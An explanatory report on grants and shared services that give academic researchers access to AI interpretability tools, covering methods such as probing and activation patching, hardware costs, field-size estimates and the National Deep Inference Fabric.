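# Grants that give researchers free access to AI interpretability tools

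## What interpretability research needs and what an access grant supplies

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model computes its outputs, by examining and altering what happens inside it. Researchers need access to the model's internals, computers powerful enough to run it, and software that can read and change its internal values partway through a computation. Large AI companies have all of this for their own models, but university and nonprofit researchers often do not. Several funders, companies and public bodies now offer these researchers access grants, which provide free use of software, computing time or hosted models, with or without cash.

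The grants range from credit on a company's text service to hours on a supercomputer, and some are of little use for looking inside a model. The following experiment illustrates why.

### One experiment, from reading to intervening

A language model is a very long calculation. Its weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and then stay fixed. The model splits input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers for every token. These lists are called activations, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as the numbers in the middle, between the words going in and the words coming out. In the largest version of Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, each list is 8,192 numbers long. The weights and activations together are the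 model's internals.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how it does this. The model might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data. Both routes produce "Austin", so researchers can't tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

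The simplest method is to record activations and train a probe on them. A probe is a small statistical model, often a linear regression, that predicts a known fact from the activations. For Dallas the fact might be its position on the map. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 29,997 places in the United States through Llama 2 and saved the activations at the last token of each name. Their probe is the matrix W that minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where A is the table of activations with one row per place, Y holds the true latitudes and longitudes, and the second term discourages large coefficients. On places not used to train the probe, it explained about 86% of the variation in position for the 70-billion-weight model. A more flexible, nonlinear probe did only slightly better.

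That result is striking, but it does not show that the model uses the map. The probe, rather than the model, could have learnt the geography by combining cruder signals, such as which state a place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by withholding whole states from the probe's training. The error rose from 0.121 to 0.188, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, so some of the geography did come from the probe. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried to address the same concern by using static word vectors, 300 numbers per name learnt from Wikipedia, as a baseline for judging such probes.

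A probe also finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends less on guesses. It is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a few active "features", which people may then be able to label. Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE with 30 million features. On the Dallas prompt, they found groups of features they could label "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin", and traced how each group fed the next.

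To find out whether those features matter, someone has to change them. An experiment that alters activations or weights and observes how the output changes is an intervention, and the commonest is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the procedure, which for the running example goes like this:

1. Run the model on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and save the activations.
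2. Run it on the Dallas prompt, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones.
3. See whether the answer moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento".
4. Repeat for every layer and token of interest.

If a patch changes the answer, the patched activations carry information that differs between the two prompts. Patching misses whatever the prompts share, such as the parts of the model that make the answer a capital city. Copying activations from a prompt that gives the right answer into one that doesn't shows which activations are enough to restore the answer, and copying the other way shows which ones the answer depends on. If a model needs two components together, restoring only one does nothing, but disrupting either one ruins the answer. Patching can also show how information moves through a model. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026)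 patched "linguist" over "actor" in short sentences and found that the effective place to patch shifted from the subject of the sentence in early layers to its final token in late ones.

A researcher can also turn a feature up or down directly, which is called steering. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with the Oakland prompt, and the model then output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, though they also found a memorised shortcut alongside it. They report that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

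The researchers all did this work at Anthropic. Claude is a closed model, meaning that its developer does not release its weights, so nobody outside the company could have repeated the experiment on it. Outsiders work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, though studying the weights is harder than downloading them.

### What it costs before the experiment starts

A model's weights must be held in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs) for the model to run at a usable speed. The usual number format takes two bytes per weight, so the memory needed in gigabytes is twice the number of weights in billions. A high-end research GPU commonly has 80 GB. Compressing each weight to four bits (half a byte) reduces the memory needed by three quarters.

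| Weights in the model | Memory at two bytes | 80 GB GPUs, at least | Memory at four bits | 80 GB GPUs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 4 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 35 GB | 1 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | about 203 GB | 3 |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 70 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

The best open-weight models are now in the last row. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. An article on the technology site IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gave the same two memory figures and remarked on the gap between a model being "downloadable" and being runnable. Models of this type use only a fraction of their weights at a time. The previous model, Kimi K3, sends each token through 16 of 896 "expert" sub-networks, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. This reduces the arithmetic but not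 the memory required, since the next token may need any of the others.

These figures are minimums, and in practice the number of GPUs is usually higher. GPUs usually come eight to a machine, so a model that needs eleven tends to be run on sixteen. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta ran its 405-billion-weight model on 16 GPUs in two machines because one machine could not hold it. The experiment also needs memory. NVIDIA's 253-billion-weight model takes about 500 GB, which *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) gives as 62 GB on each of eight GPUs. On an 80 GB GPU, that leaves about 18 GB for activations and everything else.

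Compression helps, at a price. For one recent model, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 646 GB at eight bits and 370 GB in a version that puts only the expert sub-networks into four bits. The average score over eleven tests fell by less than one point, but school-level mathematics problems lost 2.5. For someone who merely wants answers this is a bargain. For someone studying the mechanism it is more awkward, because the compressed copy is a slightly different network, and a finding about it may need checking on the original. (Moonshot trained K3 with four-bit weights in view, so there the small copy is the intended one. It still fills eighteen GPUs.)

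Once the model is running, the storage and computing time needed depend heavily on the method. Gurnee and Tegmark's activations for US places come to about half a gigabyte per layer at two bytes a number, which fits on any laptop. An SAE for a very large model needs far more. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. It needed 3 billion tokens of text, roughly half of English Wikipedia. The activations of a single layer filled about 33 terabytes after compression, and collecting them took ten eight-GPU machines six hours, or 480 GPU-hours, before any training of the SAE. Newer methods won't necessarily need less. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues,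 2026) introduced a method that trains two language models together, one to turn an activation into text and one to turn the text back into an activation.

The work also takes engineering skill, which money supplies only if it can hire the right person. On a small model, a researcher inserts a few lines of code between two steps of the calculation. On a model that spans eight GPUs, each processor may hold only a slice of the list that the researcher wants, and code that simply saves what it finds will collect fragments or duplicates. The fast software that serves large models makes this harder because it merges text from unrelated requests into one batch and cuts long documents into chunks. Goodfire had to write code that matched every activation to its document and token. It estimated that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week.

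### Why ordinary API credits do not meet the need

Most outsiders reach commercial models through an API, which sends text from a user's program to the model and returns the model's reply. Companies can subsidise this access cheaply with credits, a prepaid balance that the holder can spend only on the sponsor's service.

The OpenAI Researcher Access Program, for example, offers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for twelve months, for any of OpenAI's publicly available models, and reviews applications four times a year. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits the programme to people at academic institutions, research organisations and nonprofits that do research, in countries where the company sells its API. The programme favours researchers with little money or institutional backing, and on its programme page OpenAI encourages early-stage researchers to apply. So it is intended for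 largely the same people that a programme to widen the field would try to reach.

OpenAI lists interpretability among the areas of interest, with the question "How do these models work, mechanistically?", but the credits buy only outputs. A grantee could send the Dallas prompt with a thousand different cities and learn a good deal about the model's behaviour. Correct answers for very obscure towns would even make pure memorisation less likely. But the grantee could not look for Texas in the activations or replace it with California. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) notes more generally that commercial APIs withhold activations and gradients (measures of how a small change to each internal number would alter the output). A larger award would not provide this access, since it would only buy more text.

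API credits can still help with supporting work. Goodfire used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the responses when it tested SAEs it had trained on two Llama models, and a university group with its own GPUs could spend credits the same way.

Other free offers have the same limit. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program* describes free API credits for safety researchers, but only for the standard models. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announces free use of its models for 100,000 researchers, as a tool for doing science rather than as models opened up for study. OpenAI's external safety fellowship comes closer. It provides a stipend and computing support but no access to the company's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

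### The forms that support takes

Cash is the most flexible form of support because it can pay for both salaries and GPU rental. But a university may take part of it for overhead (indirect costs), and the grantee still has to do the engineering or hire someone to do it.

The usefulness of credits depends on what the service lets researchers do. Credits for a text-only API are of little use for the Dallas experiment, but the same amount may be very useful on a service that lets users read activations or fine-tune a model (train it further on new data).

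When a sponsor grants computing time, it reserves machines for the researcher and covers their cost, but the researcher must still load the model's weights, split the model across them and keep it running. With a shared hosted service, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, the operator provides the hardware and does this engineering. It keeps one copy of a model loaded, and many researchers send experiments to that copy. Researchers can use only the models that the operator hosts.

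The last form is the free release of a tool, which involves no application and no grantee. Goodfire put its SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B online for anyone to download, and the website Neuronpedia lets visitors browse more than five terabytes of activations and explanations. People who use a released SAE don't have to train one themselves. But to apply the Llama 3.3 70B SAE to new sentences, they still need the model itself, whose 70 billion weights take up 140 GB.

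A single project may combine several forms of support. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation for an award, private funders for supporting individual researchers, and a national supercomputing centre for the machines.

### From access to a wider field

Sponsors often describe their aim as widening access. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues want to "democratize" access to large models. Goodfire presented its first hosted service as a way to make large-scale interpretability accessible to the broader community, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes the company's later research platform as meant to democratize its expertise. Goodfire released its SAEs, however, to accelerate progress. These two aims can conflict, because the quickest way to get more findings may be to equip groups that already know the methods, without bringing in anyone new.

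For a grant to widen the field, six things have to go right in turn.

1. A barrier exists, and it is the one that the sponsor has in mind. Some questions fit an 8-billion-weight model on a single GPU, and some applicants lack training or a supervisor rather than hardware.
2. Access removes the barrier. API credits fail here for work on internals, and bare machine time fails for a group with no engineer.
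3. The grantee uses the tool. OpenAI's credits lapse after a year and do not follow a researcher who changes university.
4. Findings follow. Even expert teams with full access come away from many prompts with nothing they can interpret.
5. Newcomers enter. A newcomer here is a researcher or institution with no earlier published work on model internals, and a selection panel that rewards a track record will tend to pass them over.
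6. Newcomers stay. When the grant ends, the next large model costs as much to run as before.

Modest losses at each step add up. If each step succeeded for four in five grants, independently of the other steps, only about a quarter of grants would get through all six.

Counting successful grants would still overstate the effect, because some of those researchers would have gotten access another way. A grant's additionality is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without it. If a laboratory would otherwise have rented the same GPUs, it may use its award, publish, and bring a new university into the field, but the grant will only have saved it money.

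## Who studies model internals and what keeps others out

A sponsor needs to know who was already working on interpretability to tell whether a grant brought in newcomers. No published count seems to break down the field's authors by institution, country and sector, so sponsors have to estimate this baseline from partial figures.

### Counting the field

The number of people who study model internals depends heavily on how the field is defined. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that language and vision researchers studied the insides of networks separately for years before coming together under the name "mechanistic interpretability". The field's boundaries are still changing. A search for that phrase misses older work, as well as newer work that goes by another name.

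Recent counts differ enormously as a result. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the number of records containing the phrase in Web of Science, a database of journals and conference proceedings. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used software to assign keywords to the main-track papers of five large AI conferences. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, counted submissions to that workshop, whose programme they chaired. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a graph of the literature that also includes research blogs, which academic databases tend to omit.

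| Source | What was counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unboxing the Black Box* | Web of Science records | 2024 | 23 |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Papers at five conferences | 2025 | 100 |
| Arditi and colleagues | Workshop submissions | 2026 | 801 |
| *Mechanist* | Papers and blogs | All years | about 13,000 |

The choice of label can nearly triple a count. For 2025, Khanbayov and Kurban found 1,296 papers under the topic "large language models" but 3,720 whose keywords contained the phrase "language model". Their count of 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability, about 0.5% of the 19,800 at the five conferences, is therefore probably a minimum. The *Mechanist* graph looks like the best starting point for a proper census because it links papers to their authors and institutions through OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, though someone would still have to do the counting.

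The workshop shows the growth most clearly. Submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno) reports that over 600 people attended in 2025. Some of the increase in submissions came from people who submitted several papers. First authors with two or more papers accounted for about 6% of submissions in 2024 and 19% in 2026. Even so, these percentages imply that the number of different first authors rose about fivefold, from just under 140 to around 700.

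Many people are trying to get in, but it is unclear how many are newcomers because Arditi and colleagues did not analyse where the authors work or what they had published before. The count also includes unsuccessful attempts. The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review for incomprehensible abstracts or fabricated references.

### Companies, universities and countries

Interpretability looks like mostly company work when measured by staff, though paper counts make it look academic. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated the full-time staff of AI safety organisations from their team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The ten organisations listed under "Interpretability" have 122 people in total. Anthropic (40) and Goodfire (29) account for 57% of them, and the two university groups on the list, led by David Bau and Max Tegmark, account for 14%.

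These are rough guesses, as McAleese acknowledges, and they probably overstate the companies' share. Oxford, Edinburgh, Tel Aviv and the Technion have no interpretability entry, although researchers from all four helped write the survey by Barez and colleagues. A list of organisations can easily miss a professor with three students who work on model internals among other things. On the other hand, Google DeepMind's interpretability team is listed under a different heading.

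Paper counts exist only for broader categories than interpretability. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025. The academic share, 63%, is lower than the 71% for all generative AI papers in the same sample. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most interpretability researchers now study. It counts 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies, based on the senior author's affiliation. Google and Microsoft nonetheless had more papers than any single university.

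The nearest country-level figures cover AI safety as a whole, not interpretability alone. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University found that 21% of English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had at least one American author, 12% had at least one Chinese author and 5% had at least one German author. Over that period, Chinese output grew by 365% and US output by 66%. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the largest producers. Interpretability research may be distributed quite differently. ETO had to write its own definition even of AI safety, because the leading research repositories have no single category for it.

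### What the choice of small models reveals

If outsiders lack access to large models, we would expect their papers to study small ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues checked this when they argued for NDIF, their shared hosted service. They took the 411 works cited in a 2024 interpretability survey and removed those published before 2019, those without model experiments (surveys, tutorials, software reports), and those that covered only closed models, custom models or models other than transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. That left 184 papers.

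For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%. In 2019 and 2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

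When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues collected these figures, the leading open-weight model had 405 billion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly seven times as many. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, so it is unknown whether researchers have moved to larger models since 2024.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggested that the gap "may also be due to engineering and infrastructural barriers", but there are several reasons to doubt that lack of access explains most of it.

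Researchers often want a small model. The well-known paper "Interpretability in the Wild" traced how GPT-2 small works out which person in a sentence receives an object, and other groups trained toy networks on modular arithmetic because they could hope to understand the whole mechanism. Patching every layer and token takes thousands of runs, which are quick on a small model. Researchers with plenty of hardware also choose small models. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, could in principle have used any of Anthropic's models and chose a small one.

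The measurement is also biased towards low scores. Some older models, mainly relatives of Google's BERT, had no MMLU result, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used the score of a model of similar size. Hao and colleagues found that the median project took 123 days, not counting any wait for peer review, so many papers from the spring of 2023 must have been started before the better open-weight models existed.

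An ordinary laboratory's hardware can run models that score above 40%. Yi-34B, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest as a smaller but capable alternative, takes 68 GB at two bytes per weight and fits on four 24 GB graphics cards. Lack of access is therefore a much better explanation for why few outsiders studied models with hundreds of billions of weights than for why most studied models scoring below 40%.

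### How much computing researchers have

In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of researchers at universities and companies, 62% of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs and only 2.2% had a thousand or more. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked academics in April 2024 what hardware they could use for a single project, and the typical answer was four GPUs for days at a time. Very few rented cloud machines, since owning hardware tends to be cheaper. Access also differed by region and type of institution.

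If those four GPUs have 80 GB each, they hold 320 GB in total. That is enough for a 70-billion-weight model, with room for activations, or for a 405-billion-weight model compressed to four bits. It is far too little for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs 1,400 GB even when compressed. Many academics have older or smaller cards, and some share them with the rest of their department.

Hao and colleagues studied the hardware used in published papers. They collected 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, identified 5,889 about foundation models, and used a language model to extract hardware details. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers. Pre-training, in which a developer trains a model from scratch, took significantly more GPUs than later stages, but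 GPU use did not differ significantly between academic and industrial papers.

Only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs their authors had used. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its first author's account, 46% of those authors reported using more GPUs than they had stated in the paper, often because the paper left out some experiments.

The effect of hardware on a researcher's career is less clear. Hao and colleagues found that groups with more computing power tended to have more citations, and that citations were more strongly associated with total processing speed than with the number of GPUs. They also compared accepted papers with 613 rejected or withdrawn ones from ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that releases them. These had used less computing on average, but the two distributions were very similar. They nevertheless conclude that greater GPU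 power "translates into" a better chance of publication, which is a stronger claim than their data support. A famous laboratory has more GPUs, but it also has better-known supervisors, stronger applicants and more experience of what reviewers like, which could also explain its success.

The same caution applies to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024), which found that a widening gap in computing "coincided" with a smaller presence of academic-only teams in compute-intensive topics, especially foundation models. A shortage of machines could have driven academics out, but the figures would look the same if companies had hired them or if they had joined company teams to use the companies' machines. Academics who joined company teams would have gained access but still disappeared from the academic-only count.

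Publication data also leave out anyone who gave up. A median of four GPUs might mean that four are enough for good work, or that people with four GPUs pick questions they can answer with them. Khandelwal and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they asked about resources rather than papers. But they recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so they probably missed the least connected researchers, the group that a programme to widen access would most aim to reach.

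### Salaries, supervision and closed models

None of these surveys compares the need for hardware with newcomers' other needs. A rough calculation suggests that pay matters at least as much. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey had four contributors. If it ran four GPUs day and night for the median 123 days, at an assumed rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour, the machines would cost about 24,000 dollars. Four people paid an assumed 4,000 dollars a month would cost about 65,000 dollars if they worked full time, or about 32,000 at half time. Hardware would make up a larger share of the cost for work on the largest models, but for an ordinary project, an access grant without cash probably covers the smaller of the two costs.

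Whether free computing time is enough depends on the applicant. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) surveyed language researchers about the influence of interpretability, and 41% of respondents were doctoral students and 8% were master's students. A doctoral student with a stipend may need only computing time, but someone without a university post still needs a way to cover living costs.

Lack of supervision is the least documented barrier. Newcomers can learn the methods from free material, such as the notebooks that Barez and colleagues released to reproduce key findings, but they also need someone to tell them when an experiment doesn't test its hypothesis. The workshop figures are weak evidence of a shortage of people to do this. Solo-authored papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, or from about 13 papers to almost 200. Arditi and colleagues found that these papers read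 as more AI-generated than average, and that heavily AI-generated papers had a much lower acceptance rate. Some solo authors may have had nobody to tell them that the work wasn't ready, but others may have put in little effort, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

Outsiders can't study the internals of closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, however many GPUs or how much supervision they have. The 184-paper survey can't show how much this limits researchers, since it excluded papers that dealt only with closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their service doesn't solve this problem. They argue that a company could offer the same kind of access to its own models while keeping the weights secret, which makes this barrier a matter of company policy rather than grant budgets.

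Engineering is another barrier. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academic groups might lack engineers who specialise in the hardware. Universities also seem to give researchers little reason to build tools that would help. Only 1.5% of the papers Hao and colleagues classified contributed toolkits or infrastructure. This barrier has changed the most since those surveys.

### How far coding agents have lowered the engineering barrier

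Coding agents are AI systems that write programs, run them and fix the errors. According to Arditi and colleagues, by 2026 they could do much of the hard technical work on a PhD-level project with enough direction, and could test ideas on their own when the task was well defined. Interpretability suits them particularly well because its experiments run entirely on computers and interventions give a causal test of the results. For these reasons, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) called the field "a dream problem for research agents". Claude and Gemini were already doing such research in 2025 when instructed to.

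An AI agent could probably do much of the engineering described in the previous section. Goodfire's task of matching activations to tokens, for example, has a precise specification, and a researcher can check the result against a small model. A group without an engineer could now reasonably attempt it with an agent. It is unclear how much time this saves a newcomer, because nobody appears to have compared beginners doing the same experiment with and without an agent.

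Agents also make text-only API credits more useful, because researchers can spend them on an agent that writes code to read activations from an open-weight model running on somebody else's GPUs.

The jump in workshop submissions is consistent with a lower engineering barrier, although Arditi and colleagues did not try to separate the effect of AI tools from the field's ordinary growth. Their detector measures writing style, so it can't show who ran the experiments. Over 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated, but the researchers could still have had agents do all the coding and written the papers by hand.

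The harder part now is knowing whether the results are right. Tan saw reviewing and trusting the agents' work as the bottleneck in 2025, and built a system that checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether the results recur when the experiment is rerun, and whether they generalise. The same tools are straining peer review. By 2026 the detector flagged 17% of the workshop's reviews as entirely AI-generated. For 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had both AI-generated and human-written reviews, scores in the AI-generated reviews were 1.38 points higher on average. A newcomer without a supervisor may therefore get encouragement from a reviewer who hasn't read the paper.

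Coding agents do not reduce the need for hardware and may well increase it, because they let researchers run more experiments. An agent can help split Kimi K3.1 Pro across eighteen 80 GB GPUs, but the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had four.

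## The National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers who can't afford enough GPUs to run a large model can share them through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). This free service runs large open-weight models on a supercomputer and lets researchers read and change the models' activations over the internet. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant for NDIF in May 2024. David Bau leads the project at Northeastern University in Boston, and the hardware is at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois.

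The grant runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, which reproduces the federal award record. NSF commits the money in stages, about $1.6 million at first and $6.2 million by August 2025. It is unclear who will pay for the service after April 2028.

Most of the grant probably pays for people and software, because the computing comes from machines that NSF already funds at NCSA. The full cost of the service is therefore higher than the grant's $9 million. NDIF's team includes three software engineers and an outreach manager alongside five professors, so the grant pays for engineering that academic groups often lack.

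### From a few lines of code to a result

Researchers write their experiments in NNsight, a free Python library that the same team built on PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate it on Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt "The truth is the". They change the values of three neurons, which are numbers that a layer computes on the way to its output. Setting these neurons to 10 at the last token in a middle layer makes the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines of code in NNsight and six in plain PyTorch.

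In the published design, the experiment goes through these steps:

1. NNsight downloads a skeleton of the model, which gives the name and shape of each part but contains no weights. An ordinary laptop can hold it.
2. The researcher writes the edit inside a marked block of code. NNsight doesn't run these lines immediately but records them as operations to carry out later. It can also test them on dummy data, which catches errors such as lists of the wrong length.
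3. At the end of the block, NNsight assembles the recorded operations into an "intervention graph". If the researcher has added the setting "remote=True", it sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
4. NDIF puts the request in a queue and then passes it to the GPUs that hold the model.
5. The model runs on the prompt. When it reaches the chosen layer, the server sets the three neurons to 10, and the model carries on with the altered values.
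6. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving. Here that is the model's final output, from which the laptop picks out the most likely next word.

The intervention graph lets researchers write an experiment on one computer and run it on another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define the model's calculation as a graph C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A the set of operations and E the set of arrows between them. The researcher's edit is a second, much smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Arrows called "getters", G ⊆ V × A′, carry values from the model into the edit, and arrows called "setters", S ⊆ V′ × A, carry altered values back. In the example, a getter takes the layer's list of neurons, the edit overwrites three entries, and a setter returns the list to the model.

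The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an edit can't depend on a value that the model computes only after the edit takes effect. A researcher who wants to copy a late activation into an earlier layer needs two runs. NNsight can send several runs as one request and keep values from one run on the server for use in the next. The Dallas experiment could save the Oakland activations in one run and insert them in another. It could also put both prompts in one batch. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues batched a sentence about the Colosseum with one about the Louvre, and copying a single activation from the first to the second changed the answer from "Paris" to "Rome".

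NDIF also handles models that span several GPUs. The server gathers the slices of a list from the GPUs, runs the researcher's operations on the complete list and splits it up again. The researcher can therefore use the same code whether a model runs on one GPU or sixteen.

Downloads can still be slow if a researcher saves too much. Gurnee and Tegmark's place-name activations came to about half a gigabyte per layer. All 80 layers would come to about 39 GB and take eleven minutes to download at 60 MB a second, the network speed in one of the NDIF tests. A researcher can instead train a probe on the server and download only the finished probe. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code for this on Llama 3.1 405B.

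### How many users share one model

An intervention may need the GPUs for only a second or two, and the researcher then spends much longer thinking about the result. An eight-GPU machine costs about $140,000 a year to keep running at an assumed two dollars per GPU-hour, whether or not anyone is using it. Supercomputing centres usually reserve whole machines for one user at a time, so the GPUs sit idle between that user's experiments. NDIF runs a shared copy of the model, so other people's experiments can use the GPUs during that time.

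Sharing one copy of a model is dangerous if users can run any program on the server. Anthropic's internal research tool, Garçon, allows this, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that each Garçon user therefore needs a separate copy of the model. An NDIF request is instead a graph of recorded operations. Researchers keep much of their flexibility because NNsight covers all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on lists and tables of numbers.

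NDIF applies an edit for one request and then removes it, so the next user gets the unedited model, which still answers "truth". Users can't change the shared weights, so experiments that alter weights use a copy. Users also need the developer's permission for each model, because NNsight downloads the model's skeleton from Hugging Face, where most developers publish their models and control who can download them.

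In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, users take turns. A long request, such as training a probe, holds up everyone behind it unless NDIF runs a second copy of the model. The team planned to let several experiments run at once by combining users' prompts into one batch and confining each experiment to its own rows.

### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with exclusive use of a machine with four H100 GPUs. They used Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion weights, and timed how long it took to get each model ready and to run activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences. The last column below, calculated from their timings, gives the number of batches after which the exclusive machine has made up for its slower start.

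| Weights | Exclusive machine: loading | Exclusive machine: one batch | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: one batch | Batches to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 s | 0.02 s | 0.15 s | 0.54 s | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 s | 0.12 s | 0.36 s | 0.49 s | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 s | 0.26 s | 0.32 s | 0.55 s | 11 |
| 30 billion | 11.34 s | 0.91 s | 0.34 s | 1.30 s | 29 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 s | 1.89 s | 0.42 s | 2.74 s | 27 |

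In the reported tests, NDIF was faster than the exclusive machine for models of about 3 billion weights or more, but only when model loading time was included. Patching was slower on NDIF at every size, because each request has to travel to the server and back. For one batch on the largest model, including loading, NDIF took about 3 seconds and the exclusive machine about 26. But a full patching experiment covers every layer and token, which can easily take hundreds of batches, at which point the exclusive machine would be ahead. The break-even point was later for Llama 3.1 70B, at about 114 batches. Sending many runs in one request should reduce the delay from these trips.

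The speed comparison therefore matters mainly to people who already have four H100s. For everyone else, NDIF makes it possible to run the experiment at all. Waiting time could matter more to them than a one-second delay, but there is less evidence about it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated many people using the service at once, but each simulated user sent a prompt of at most 24 tokens and saved the output of one layer, which is a much smaller workload than many real experiments.

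They also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers and pass the activations along. The two systems ran a model without patching at about the same speed. NDIF was much faster at patching, because a Petals user has to download the activations, edit them on their own machine and upload them again, whereas NDIF edits them on the server and can return just the final score. The test ran each system on a single GPU, so it did not measure how Petals performs across many volunteers' machines.

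On a researcher's own hardware, NNsight has no speed advantage over three other libraries. Each of the four took about a third of a second to patch Llama 3.1 8B.

### Who can use it and which models it offers

Researchers can use NDIF without submitting a proposal. They create an account, receive a free key and can start at once. *The Fabric* restricts NDIF's computing resources to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator, although anyone can run NNsight on their own machines. However, NDIF's *Get Started* describes all the models as open for public use, so it is unclear how strictly NDIF applies the restriction.

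Open registration gives NDIF an important advantage over a competitive grant for widening the field, because no selection panel can favour applicants with a track record. Some extras have involved selection, however. In 2025, researchers had to apply to a "hot-swapping" programme to be among the first to try many new models, according to NDIF's (2025) announcement on Bluesky.

In mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed four models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, were "warm". Presumably, hot models are already in GPU memory and NDIF loads warm ones on request. If so, the first person to use a warm model has to wait for it to load and loses the main speed advantage in the benchmarks. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also shows smaller models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the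 image generator FLUX.1-Schnell.

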